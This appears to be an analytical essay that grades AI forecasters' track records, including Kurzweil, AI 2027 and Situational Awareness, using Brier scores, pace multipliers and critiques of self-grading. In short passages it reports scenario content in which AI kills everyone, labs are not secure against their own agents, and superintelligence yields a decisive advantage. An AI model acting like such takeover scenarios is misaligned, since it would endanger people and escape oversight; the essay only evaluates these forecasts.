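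Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made 147 predictions for 2009 in the late 1990s and later graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. By his count, which Luu (2022) quotes in a review of futurists' records, 115 were correct and another 12 were nearly correct, or 86% in total. He still cited that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), and gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a miss. In an earlier count, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct", or 102 (94%) with the nearly correct ones included.

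Other people have graded Kurzweil's predictions far lower than he did. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers independently judged the 2009 predictions. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide about the rest. A second group of volunteers put those shares at 30% and 57%. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu rates the predictions that Kurzweil graded 86% accurate as 7% accurate.

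Much of the disagreement probably comes from predictions that make several claims at once. If a prediction has four parts, each with an independent 80% chance of coming true, all four will come true 41% of the time, but at least three will do so 82% of the time. A grader who requires only three correct parts could pass twice as many predictions as one who requires all four, even if they agree on every fact. One reader regraded some of Kurzweil's predictions, failing any with a part that was clearly wrong, and passed only 10–20%. The same reader thought Kurzweil would do better if people graded each sentence separately.

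Vague wording also lets a charitable grader pass a prediction that a strict grader would fail. But misunderstandings tend to hurt the forecaster. Most random statements about the future are false, so a grader who misreads a correct prediction will usually mark it wrong.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 predictions. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they classed 24% as true or weakly true and 67% as false or weakly false. Several of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality, including one that phone calls would have three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

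Kurzweil gave no probabilities and no one adjusted for the difficulty of his predictions, so his own percentages and the volunteers' are not scores in the way a Brier score is. In a 2022 review, Luu gave Bryan Caplan 100% and attributed this to Caplan's very conservative predictions and his habit of taking the other side of other people's bad bets. This record is evidence that Caplan picks his bets well, but it doesn't show that he knows more than Kurzweil about how technology will develop.

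### Human-level AI by the end of 2025

In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year." He gave no test for this. Taylor grades it "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 models were better than nearly everyone at some tasks and worse than most people at others, so people could disagree about whether they were "smarter." Since "probably" means at least a 50% chance, Musk's Brier score would be 0.25 or worse if the prediction failed.

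In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as an AI "smarter than any human at anything," might arrive that year, and added, "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." The claim about 2025 can hardly be proved wrong, because saying that something might happen is compatible with almost any probability. Taken literally, "next year for sure" is a 100% forecast for 2026.

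Victor Taelin, a programmer, gave a clearer criterion. In 2024 he offered to bet up to 100k that his company, HOC, would "have AGI by end of 2025." He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems "as competently as myself" in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Taylor grades the prediction as false.

Taelin's test is much narrower than the usual meaning of AGI, and other companies may have come closer to passing it than his did. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that a system from Harmonic wrote formal proofs for five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. That would not have won Taelin the bet, because he had specified that the AGI would be HOC's.

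Only one of the twelve predictions that Taylor graded came with a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36 and his log score is −0.92. His forecast sounds at least as rash as Musk's, but people can credit him for leaving a 40% chance of being wrong.

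### A full day's work and a gigawatt

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that by the middle of 2026 models would be able to "autonomously work for full days", by which he meant eight working hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides the usual evidence on this. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it, then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, puts the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

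Schrittwieser was right, with time to spare, if success half the time is enough. But an employer would not say that someone could work alone for a full day if half the work had to be thrown away. A stricter standard is 80%, which means odds of success of 4 to 1 rather than 1 to 1. Suppose that halving the length of a task doubles a model's odds of completing it. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours then has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, on an eight-hour task, and reaches 80% only on tasks of four hours or less. On that assumption, Schrittwieser was wrong by the 80% standard unless the true 50% horizon was at least 32 hours, and METR's tasks are too short to measure a horizon that long.

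The stricter standard would not delay success by much if progress continues. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said in early 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every five months, so a model with a 32-hour horizon would arrive about five months after one with a 16-hour horizon. METR's tasks also come mainly from software and are less messy than most people's daily work.

Ren and Khoja (2025) avoided this dispute in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* by stating their forecast precisely. They gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027, METR or another public evaluation would show that AI agents could do software engineering tasks of at least eight hours "at a 50% success rate or higher". METR's result appears to satisfy that ten months early, which would give them a Brier score of 0.01. Their forecast was less ambitious than Schrittwieser's, with a later deadline and only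 one kind of work.

In 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford observed that no data centre with a capacity of a gigawatt was yet operating, but he thought it "very likely we will see fully operational 1GW data centers before mid-2026." *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation on 4 September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. By that estimate Wildeford was wrong, and two months after his deadline the largest site was still about 5% short of a gigawatt.

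This was a much better prediction than most of the failures on Taylor's list, but a yes-or-no score doesn't measure how close it came. If "very likely" meant 90%, his Brier score is 0.81, the same as if he had given 90% to something that came nowhere near happening. He could have shown his knowledge of the subject by forecasting the size of the largest data centre on 1 July, with a range. Readers can reasonably give him some credit for a near miss if they do the same for people whose predictions they like less.

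### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the result favoured Yudkowsky by two to one. Someone who had trusted Christiano nine times as much as Yudkowsky would now trust him four and a half times as much. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought even this update was far too strong, and proposed a ratio of about 1.05 instead of two.

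The details of the 2025 contest also weaken the result. Google and OpenAI each announced a model that solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold. Epoch AI looked up the problems' difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated all five solved problems at 25 or below, and only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems that easy. He rated the sixth at 50, a level that only two other problems had reached in that period, and no AI found the right answer to it.

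Epoch AI concluded that the models had become more reliable but gained little new ability, since earlier systems could already solve problems about as hard as those five. The same models might have missed gold in a slightly harder year. Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI with four contests to try would probably get at least one fairly easy set, and that this accounted for most of his probability. He also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen in 2025. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that question, so it can't change the ratio.

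Others involved were more accurate than Yudkowsky. Under the same post, a commenter estimated a 30% chance of gold, and a trader reported pushing the price of the new Manifold market down from 58% to 40%. That 40% was two and a half times Yudkowsky's probability and five times Christiano's. The market had few traders at that stage and some odd price movements, but its traders have a stronger claim than Yudkowsky to credit for foreseeing the gold medal. Christiano suspected that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%.

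Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about larger questions that would have been more informative. Yudkowsky said he had listed several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over four years before the world ends, and a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he found it hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

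### Forecasters who expected slower progress

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published "Bio Anchors", a report that estimated how much computation training an AGI would take. She based the estimate on comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain and the total computation in all animal brains during evolution, then projected when AI developers would have that much. She put AGI around the 2050s, and in 2022 moved her estimate up to 2040.

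Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Ajeya Cotra's model was mostly right except for one important number, the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. She measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her forecast of spending on AI was close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and later figures from Epoch AI put the improvement at 200%. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

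The effect on the date is easy to see with a simplified version. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap to AGI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude. The number of years needed to cross it at a growth rate of g is

years = 12 / log₁₀ g

At 3.6-fold growth the wait is 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it is just under 12. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises growth to about 8.3-fold (3.6 × 3.0 / 1.3) and shortens the wait to 13 years. Cotra's real model was more complicated, but when John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 successor to it, the median shifted by a similar amount, from 2043 to 2030.

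Cotra had admitted that she spent the least time on algorithms. Her figure for them came mainly from one study of image recognition, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have settled her conclusion in advance, in which case a better figure would only have led her to adjust something else. Alexander replied that there had been hardly any other research to choose from. The commenter answered that Cotra's later update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. This shows that the model was flexible, but it isn't much evidence about her motives, because most honest models of an unknown future are flexible too.

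When Alexander concluded that the 2050s no longer look plausible, he was comparing Cotra's date with other people's current forecasts, not with the arrival of AGI. So far, only her growth rates have proved wrong. If AGI arrives in 2030, her forecast will have been poor, since her report gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Someone who had given 50% would then deserve at least five times as much weight. If AGI arrives after 2040, her original median of 2053 will have been closer than the 2027 that some people now predict.

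Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made the only fully correct prediction on Taylor's list for 2025. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had drawn up a set of tasks for a bet on AI progress up to the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps solve the reading comprehension task, but far fewer than five in total.

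Marcus deserves credit for this prediction, but it was not a bold one because the bet still had two years to run. If he had given this outcome 95% and an optimist had given it 80%, the result would favour Marcus by only 1.2 to one. Brundage predicted that in 2025 AI would gain capabilities dangerous enough to cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor marks that prediction as probably false.

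Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, argues that generative AI is a bubble and that the models have stopped improving. Luu compared Zitron's predictions with what followed. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the large technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, revenue rose by 15% and 23% at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and by 17% and 18% at Microsoft. Zitron also called Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million.

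The Gemini prediction gave a number and a deadline, and it clearly missed. The Meta prediction is less specific, so, as Luu admits, someone could say that Meta is dying and has not died yet. But Zitron's stated reason was that these companies had run out of growth, and their revenue shows that they hadn't.

Luu also chose predictions with some care, after seeing a list of Zitron's failures on a forum for enthusiasts of rapid AI progress. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without specifying right or wrong ones, read the posts it linked to, and dropped predictions that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true. Luu dropped, for example, the prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The forum's list wrongly counted this as a failure, since OpenAI did raise the money.

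Some of Zitron's readers would count the prediction as a success. Luu replies that a company whose costs exceed its revenue must do one of the two things he predicted, so the prediction deserved a probability of about 99.9% and is almost no evidence of skill. That is fair, but leaving out easy successes lowers the share he got right. Luu's judgement that Zitron's confidence sometimes amounts to 99.9999% is more doubtful. A wrong prediction at that level has a log score of −13.8, compared with −2.3 at 90%, and Zitron never stated either number.

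Luu is plainly hostile to Zitron and expects the review to contain mistakes. One reader persuaded Luu that a prediction apparently about GPT-5 was about GPT-4.5. Several of Zitron's claims about the finances of AI companies remain open, since rising revenue at Google doesn't settle whether OpenAI will ever make a profit. Zitron's future predictions may be harder to check, because Luu finds that he has made fewer dated ones since saying that he no longer finds it very useful "to attach things to time".

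### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

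Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, because interns need supervision too, but it is unclear how much of the work the system did. The definition also sets no limit on how much help the system can receive.

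OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, so its verdict deserves the same caution as Kurzweil's 86%. A company's target also differs from a forecast about somebody else's work, since OpenAI could put more researchers on the project if it fell behind. The announcement is still decent evidence against the view that nothing of the kind would exist by 2026. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be easier to judge if an outside group agreed on the test beforehand.

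### Predictions due on 31 December 2026

Taylor's list includes a number of predictions that run out this month or have no exact deadline within 2026. The table shows how some of them stood on the evidence available by October:

| Forecaster | Prediction for 2026 | Standing in October |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | Not met |
| David Patterson | AGI, meaning AI "capable of doing all jobs" | Not met |
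| Emad Mostaque | AI "probably" better, faster and cheaper at any job done through a screen | Not met |
| Mustafa Suleyman | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | Not met |
| Davidad | AI "probably" improving its own algorithms in a closed loop | Not met on the companies' own accounts |
| Victor Taelin | AGI, "more likely than not" | Depends on the definition |
| Eric Schmidt | "World-class mathematicians" that are AIs | Arguably met |
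| Gary Marcus | Humanoid robots for the home "all demo and very little product" | No threshold given |

Musk's and Patterson's predictions appear to have failed, because an AI that met either one should also pass Metaculus's test for weakly general AI, and that question was still open in late October. Mostaque's prediction also appears to have failed if OpenAI's own agents need help with half a day's research. In September, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Despite this fast growth, the loop Davidad described is not closed while people direct the work.

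Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has the best case. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The company warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to decide how important the proven results are. The manuscripts may also help Taelin. If he still defines AGI as an AI that can prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he can, he has a good argument that it exists, though few other people would call that AGI.

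Musk's "for sure" and Patterson's claim that there was "zero chance" of missing the deadline would each receive a log score of minus infinity if nothing changes by New Year's Eve. Mostaque and Davidad said only "probably", so the same failure would lower their scores far less.

Ren and Khoja gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could watch a video of a chess game and reliably tell whether a player had broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they have deliberately touched. To qualify, the system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, after people have had ample opportunity to look for videos that fool it. Their Brier score will be 0.36 if an AI manages this in time and 0.16 otherwise.

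## Scenarios graded against events

A scenario is a detailed story about the future, with dates. Readers can't score it like a single probability, because its author seldom says how likely each event is, and the story is almost certain to go wrong somewhere. Suppose a scenario contains 20 independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening. All 20 would happen only 1.2% of the time. An author who got 16 right would have done as well as expected, even though four of the events did not happen.

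Events in a scenario about AI are not independent, because many of them depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each event has a 95% chance of happening if progress is fast and 65% if it is slow. Each event still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all 20 happen is about 18%, compared with about 1% if they were independent. Twenty hits in such a scenario are weaker evidence of skill than 20 hits on unrelated questions, because the author may have made one good guess about the speed of progress and then drawn the obvious conclusions from it.

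Some graders split a scenario into separate claims and mark each one. Others estimate how quickly the world is moving along the path the scenario described.

### What 2026 Looks Like

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades its claims about 2022 to 2024. The grader counted anything that could reasonably pass as a meaningful prediction, including the remark that in 2022 "the hype is building".

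Each claim received 0 for correctness if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was unambiguously right. Jonny also rated difficulty from 1 to 5. A claim that was already common knowledge got 1, expert consensus got 2, and a speculative claim that followed existing trends got 3. Claims that went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed got 4, and prescient ones with no trend to go on got 5. These are the results for correctness:

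| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

(The published totals for the middle two columns are 8 and 6, which is an addition error.)

This is a good result for a story written a year before ChatGPT came out. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a commenter pointed to Grok-2, a model from that year that used about 3 × 10²⁵. Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that hype would begin to fade in 2024 and that "lots of new fabs" would ease the chip shortage. Seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Jonny thought Kokotajlo was more accurate about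 technology than about society, and that he somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do.

Jonny spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on a later scenario. Lifland had not reviewed every mark and did not endorse them all. Jonny reports a mean correctness of 1.43, but the counts in the table give 1.34.

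Jonny multiplies each prediction's correctness by its difficulty to get a "smartness" score, which averaged 3.37 out of 10. Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50 in an earlier review that used the same scales, but Jonny considers the comparison unfair because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. The score also encourages wild guesses, because wrong predictions lose no points. A prediction of difficulty 5 with a 20% chance of being right earns 2 points on average, the same as stating something everyone already knows.

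Graders also have to decide how much the details matter. A commenter who appears to be Kokotajlo conceded that "the thing with the Mormons totally didn't happen", but joked that the story's prediction of a splintering internet might be "basically on track" because Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social. Scott Alexander was similarly lenient, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could take the story for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario.

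### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen promoted the new scenario partly on the record of its 2021 predecessor, introducing Kokotajlo as a researcher whose earlier AI predictions "have held up well".

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI agents to speed up its own research. In 2025 the agents are impressive but unreliable. They automate much of coding in early 2026, and by the middle of that year China has merged its AI projects and made computing power a priority. OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, and AI kills everyone in one of them. The authors presented 2027 as a plausible year rather than their median forecast.

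Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the story with events up to the end of 2025. For each prediction that gave a number, they estimated a pace multiplier:

m = actual speed of progress / speed of progress in the scenario

A multiplier (m) of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. If m stays constant, something that takes T months in the scenario takes T/m months in reality. A milestone that AI 2027 puts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months with a multiplier of 0.65 and arrive in December 2027.

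They put the overall pace at about 65%, with a range of 58% to 66%. The main results were as follows, with the multiplier for valuation taken from a later comment by Lifland:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | One set of METR results | 1.04 or 0.66 |
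| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Computing power | Seven predictions | Mostly as predicted | Close to 1 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The best score started at 72% and rose 2.5 points by the middle of the year, instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated scores on this benchmark. It may have been a poor measure, since a reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that OpenAI has since rejected it because its tests were faulty and models had seen solutions in training.

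The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions the authors scored were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, with a median of 84%. If the seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight averaged only 53%. The authors instead averaged within each category and then across categories, so computing power counted only once and the overall figure was lower. They explained that they are less unsure about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a sensible reason, and the method they chose makes their scenario look worse. The choice shifts a milestone due in January 2027 by about four months.

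Any average of this kind measures speed rather than accuracy, though. If half of a scenario's predictions came true at twice the expected pace and the other half made no progress, the average would be a perfect 1. Revenue and valuation offset each other in a similar way. Their reported combined pace was about 80%, which suggests one moderate miss, but valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%.

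### The wrong curve

The grading used METR's time horizon at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. When AI 2027 came out, its website showed a graph of how the horizon would grow. Lifland had meant the curve to give a rough idea, and it did not come from the authors' model. When a critic questioned it, he compared it with simulations in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, then agreed that it was not representative.

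Real progress over 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve and 1.04 times as fast as a typical simulation. The 1.04 figure is the relevant one for judging whether the model works. But 0.66 is a fairer record of what the public was told, because readers in April 2025 saw the graph, and Kokotajlo and Alexander both posted new results on versions of it as evidence for the forecast.

### A pace of 17%

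The forecast did worst on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. A review on the blog Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast and reported that uplift was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point than they had believed.

To see how this could produce such a low figure, suppose the authors thought in April 2025 that AI made research 1.30 times as fast, and expected 1.60 by the end of the year. They later decide that the true figures were 1.05 in April and 1.35 at the end of the year. Uplift grew by 0.30, as predicted, but measured from the original estimate of 1.30 it grew by only 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted growth.

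Lifland gave a similar explanation, but wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which, taken literally, would be a multiplier of 0.83. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grading compared one guess with another. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source programmers down, while the median estimate among staff at Anthropic was that AI had doubled their coding speed.

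### Predictions without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In the scenario, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, but it also struggled to attract users. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted misses too. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while they put the real lead among US companies at two months or less.

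Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. A long passage says that companies train models to follow a written specification, and the authors say this was already true when they published it. Other predictions count as correct only under generous grading. The authors called AI's ability to help make bioweapons "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that both companies had done so as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Another reader pointed out that the project's graph seemed to show OpenBrain's model Agent-1 with a time horizon of at least a week, far beyond any model that existed, and asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct.

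Self-grading seems to have distorted AI 2027's numbers very little. One reader said they would have guessed a pace of 75–80%, higher than the authors' own figure, whereas Kurzweil graded himself far higher than everyone else did. The qualitative verdicts deserve more suspicion because the authors wrote the passages and decided what would count as fulfilling them.

Independent gradings are scarce. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked the scenario in mid-July 2025 and concluded that agents were already behind. By then, only 13% of the time had passed between the scenario's publication and June 2027, when the post expected OpenBrain to have fully self-improving AI. A commenter on the post also suspected serious grading problems in OSWorld, a test of how well models use computers.

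### The 2026 updates

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as a single figure. This doesn't show that AI sped up by ten percentage points, because they also changed what they graded. They dropped the computing-power predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been much slower than predicted. They also split uplift into separate estimates for public models and models companies use internally. By late November, the AI Futures Project had published no newer grading.

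They thought AI 2027's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had done very well and its section on mid-2026 much worse. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the security rating the scenario gives OpenBrain, because neither company was secure against its own AI agents. The largest error was in a survey of how much the public cares about AI, which had shown no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a different survey question, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but forecasters can't replace a measure after it goes against them and still count the prediction as correct.

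The update also shows that verdicts can be loose when nobody has set a margin of error. AI 2027 placed China's best models about six months behind OpenBrain's. An earlier version of the post by Lifland and colleagues put the real gap at about four months and called the prediction "basically right". The later version put the gap at about seven months and still called the prediction "basically right".

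The scenario predicts that by the end of this month, December 2026, its leading company will have annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so the revenue prediction has probably come true early. The valuation looks too high, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at about $1.4 trillion. The scenario's original model also implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, which METR can't check because its tasks are too short.

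### Why being on schedule proves little so far

A commenter on Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 combines two stories. In the first, AI improves at roughly its usual rate until early 2027. In the second, it takes over most office work in a short time. All the grading so far covers the first story, and many people who reject the second would have predicted something similar for 2025.

The review argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower change would predict much the same things until a very powerful AI exists. Lifland replied that there will be evidence before then, though it will need careful interpretation, and the reviewer softened the claim. But Lifland and Kokotajlo had written in February that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with much confidence whether AI would take off in 2027.

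The mathematics of the original model supports the commenter. In about 40% of its simulations, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. Here is how it compares with a horizon that simply doubles every 4.5 months (the model also assumes that AI will speed up research, which is left out here):

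| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 36 | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves differ by less than a tenth after nine months, about the period the first grading covered, and no measurement of time horizons is precise enough to tell them apart. A pace of 1.04 is therefore good evidence that the model was accurate early on, but hardly any evidence that progress will accelerate as the scenario requires.

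### titotal's critique and the authors' replies

The graph's critic was titotal, a computational physicist who examined the forecast's model and code in their spare time. titotal objected mainly to the accelerating curve, which becomes infinite within a fixed time, so the starting point hardly matters. When someone on Reddit changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman coding was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

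titotal conceded that such a curve might still work as an approximation over a short period, but found the arguments for it weak. The authors had also assigned about 40% to a curve they called exponential, but this too accelerated once the model added the effect of AI on research. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters believed that AI tools had made it only 3–30% faster. METR had published only 11 data points, and titotal drew two curves that fitted them equally well. One reached infinity by 2030 and the other reached a few months.

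Another objection concerned the authors' preferred model, which appeared to fit a curve to results from RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. The simulation used a range of dates entered by each forecaster instead of that fit. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then found the dates in one of its tables and apologised, but still considered the write-up misleading.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They replied that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, that their forecast was still the best available, and that critics should try to build a better one. At first they said the critique would not move their median significantly, but Lifland later edited the reply to say it might. titotal declined to offer another model and advised people to make plans that would work whether AI progressed quickly or slowly.

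Titotal seems to have been largely right about the model itself. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about how much the trend will accelerate. They added separate methods based on uplift and on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for automated coding, which Kokotajlo found striking, though the authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs to match their existing beliefs. Lifland also noted that he had been right to distrust the old model, which gave December 2028 for superhuman coding while his own median was 2030.

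A forecast date can still be right when the argument for it is bad. titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. By its authors' figures, most of its numerical predictions have run late rather than failed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates for automated coding earlier.

### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He used "AGI" to mean models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The essay argues from trends instead of narrating events month by month, but it also makes a series of connected predictions, and at least three people have graded it.

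In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's prediction that effective compute, the measure Cotra used, would grow about tenfold a year. He found it "roughly supported", although individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the predicted trend, equivalent to being up to half a year early or late at that growth rate. In March 2026, Jamie Harris reviewed a wider range of Aschenbrenner's claims and found that models had reached the benchmarks, but the leap in ability that Aschenbrenner called "shocking" had not felt that way.

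A third scorecard followed in mid-2026 from someone who runs a website tracking the essay, with much of the research and drafting done by Claude. It divides the essay into eight predictions:

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of the forecast |
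| Open-source AI fades and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives someone a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Aschenbrenner's essay forecast that revenue would reach about $100 billion a year. The graders disagreed about the actual figure, but both judged him behind schedule. Harris's most generous figure was $60 billion, while the scorecard cited reports that add up to roughly $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic alone was reportedly above $65 billion by the end of July, so the graders' judgment may have been out of date before the summer ended.

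The verdict on open-source AI was the most disputed. The scorecard counted the prediction as wrong because freely available Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best private ones. One commenter thought the gap was much larger and called the prediction a miss, but not a clear one. One could also read Aschenbrenner as saying only that the very best models would stay private, which they have. The scorecard rejected that reading because the essay's policy advice, which treats the models as state secrets, needs the stronger claim. It graded the prediction as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024, and promised to reopen the question if the gap exceeds 18 months for two model generations in a row.

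That is stricter than AI 2027's assessment of itself. China's lag of several months was closer to AI 2027's prediction of about six months than to Aschenbrenner's expectation that secrecy would keep rivals out. The two scenarios agreed about how fast AI would improve, so most of the evidence that supports one also supports the other.

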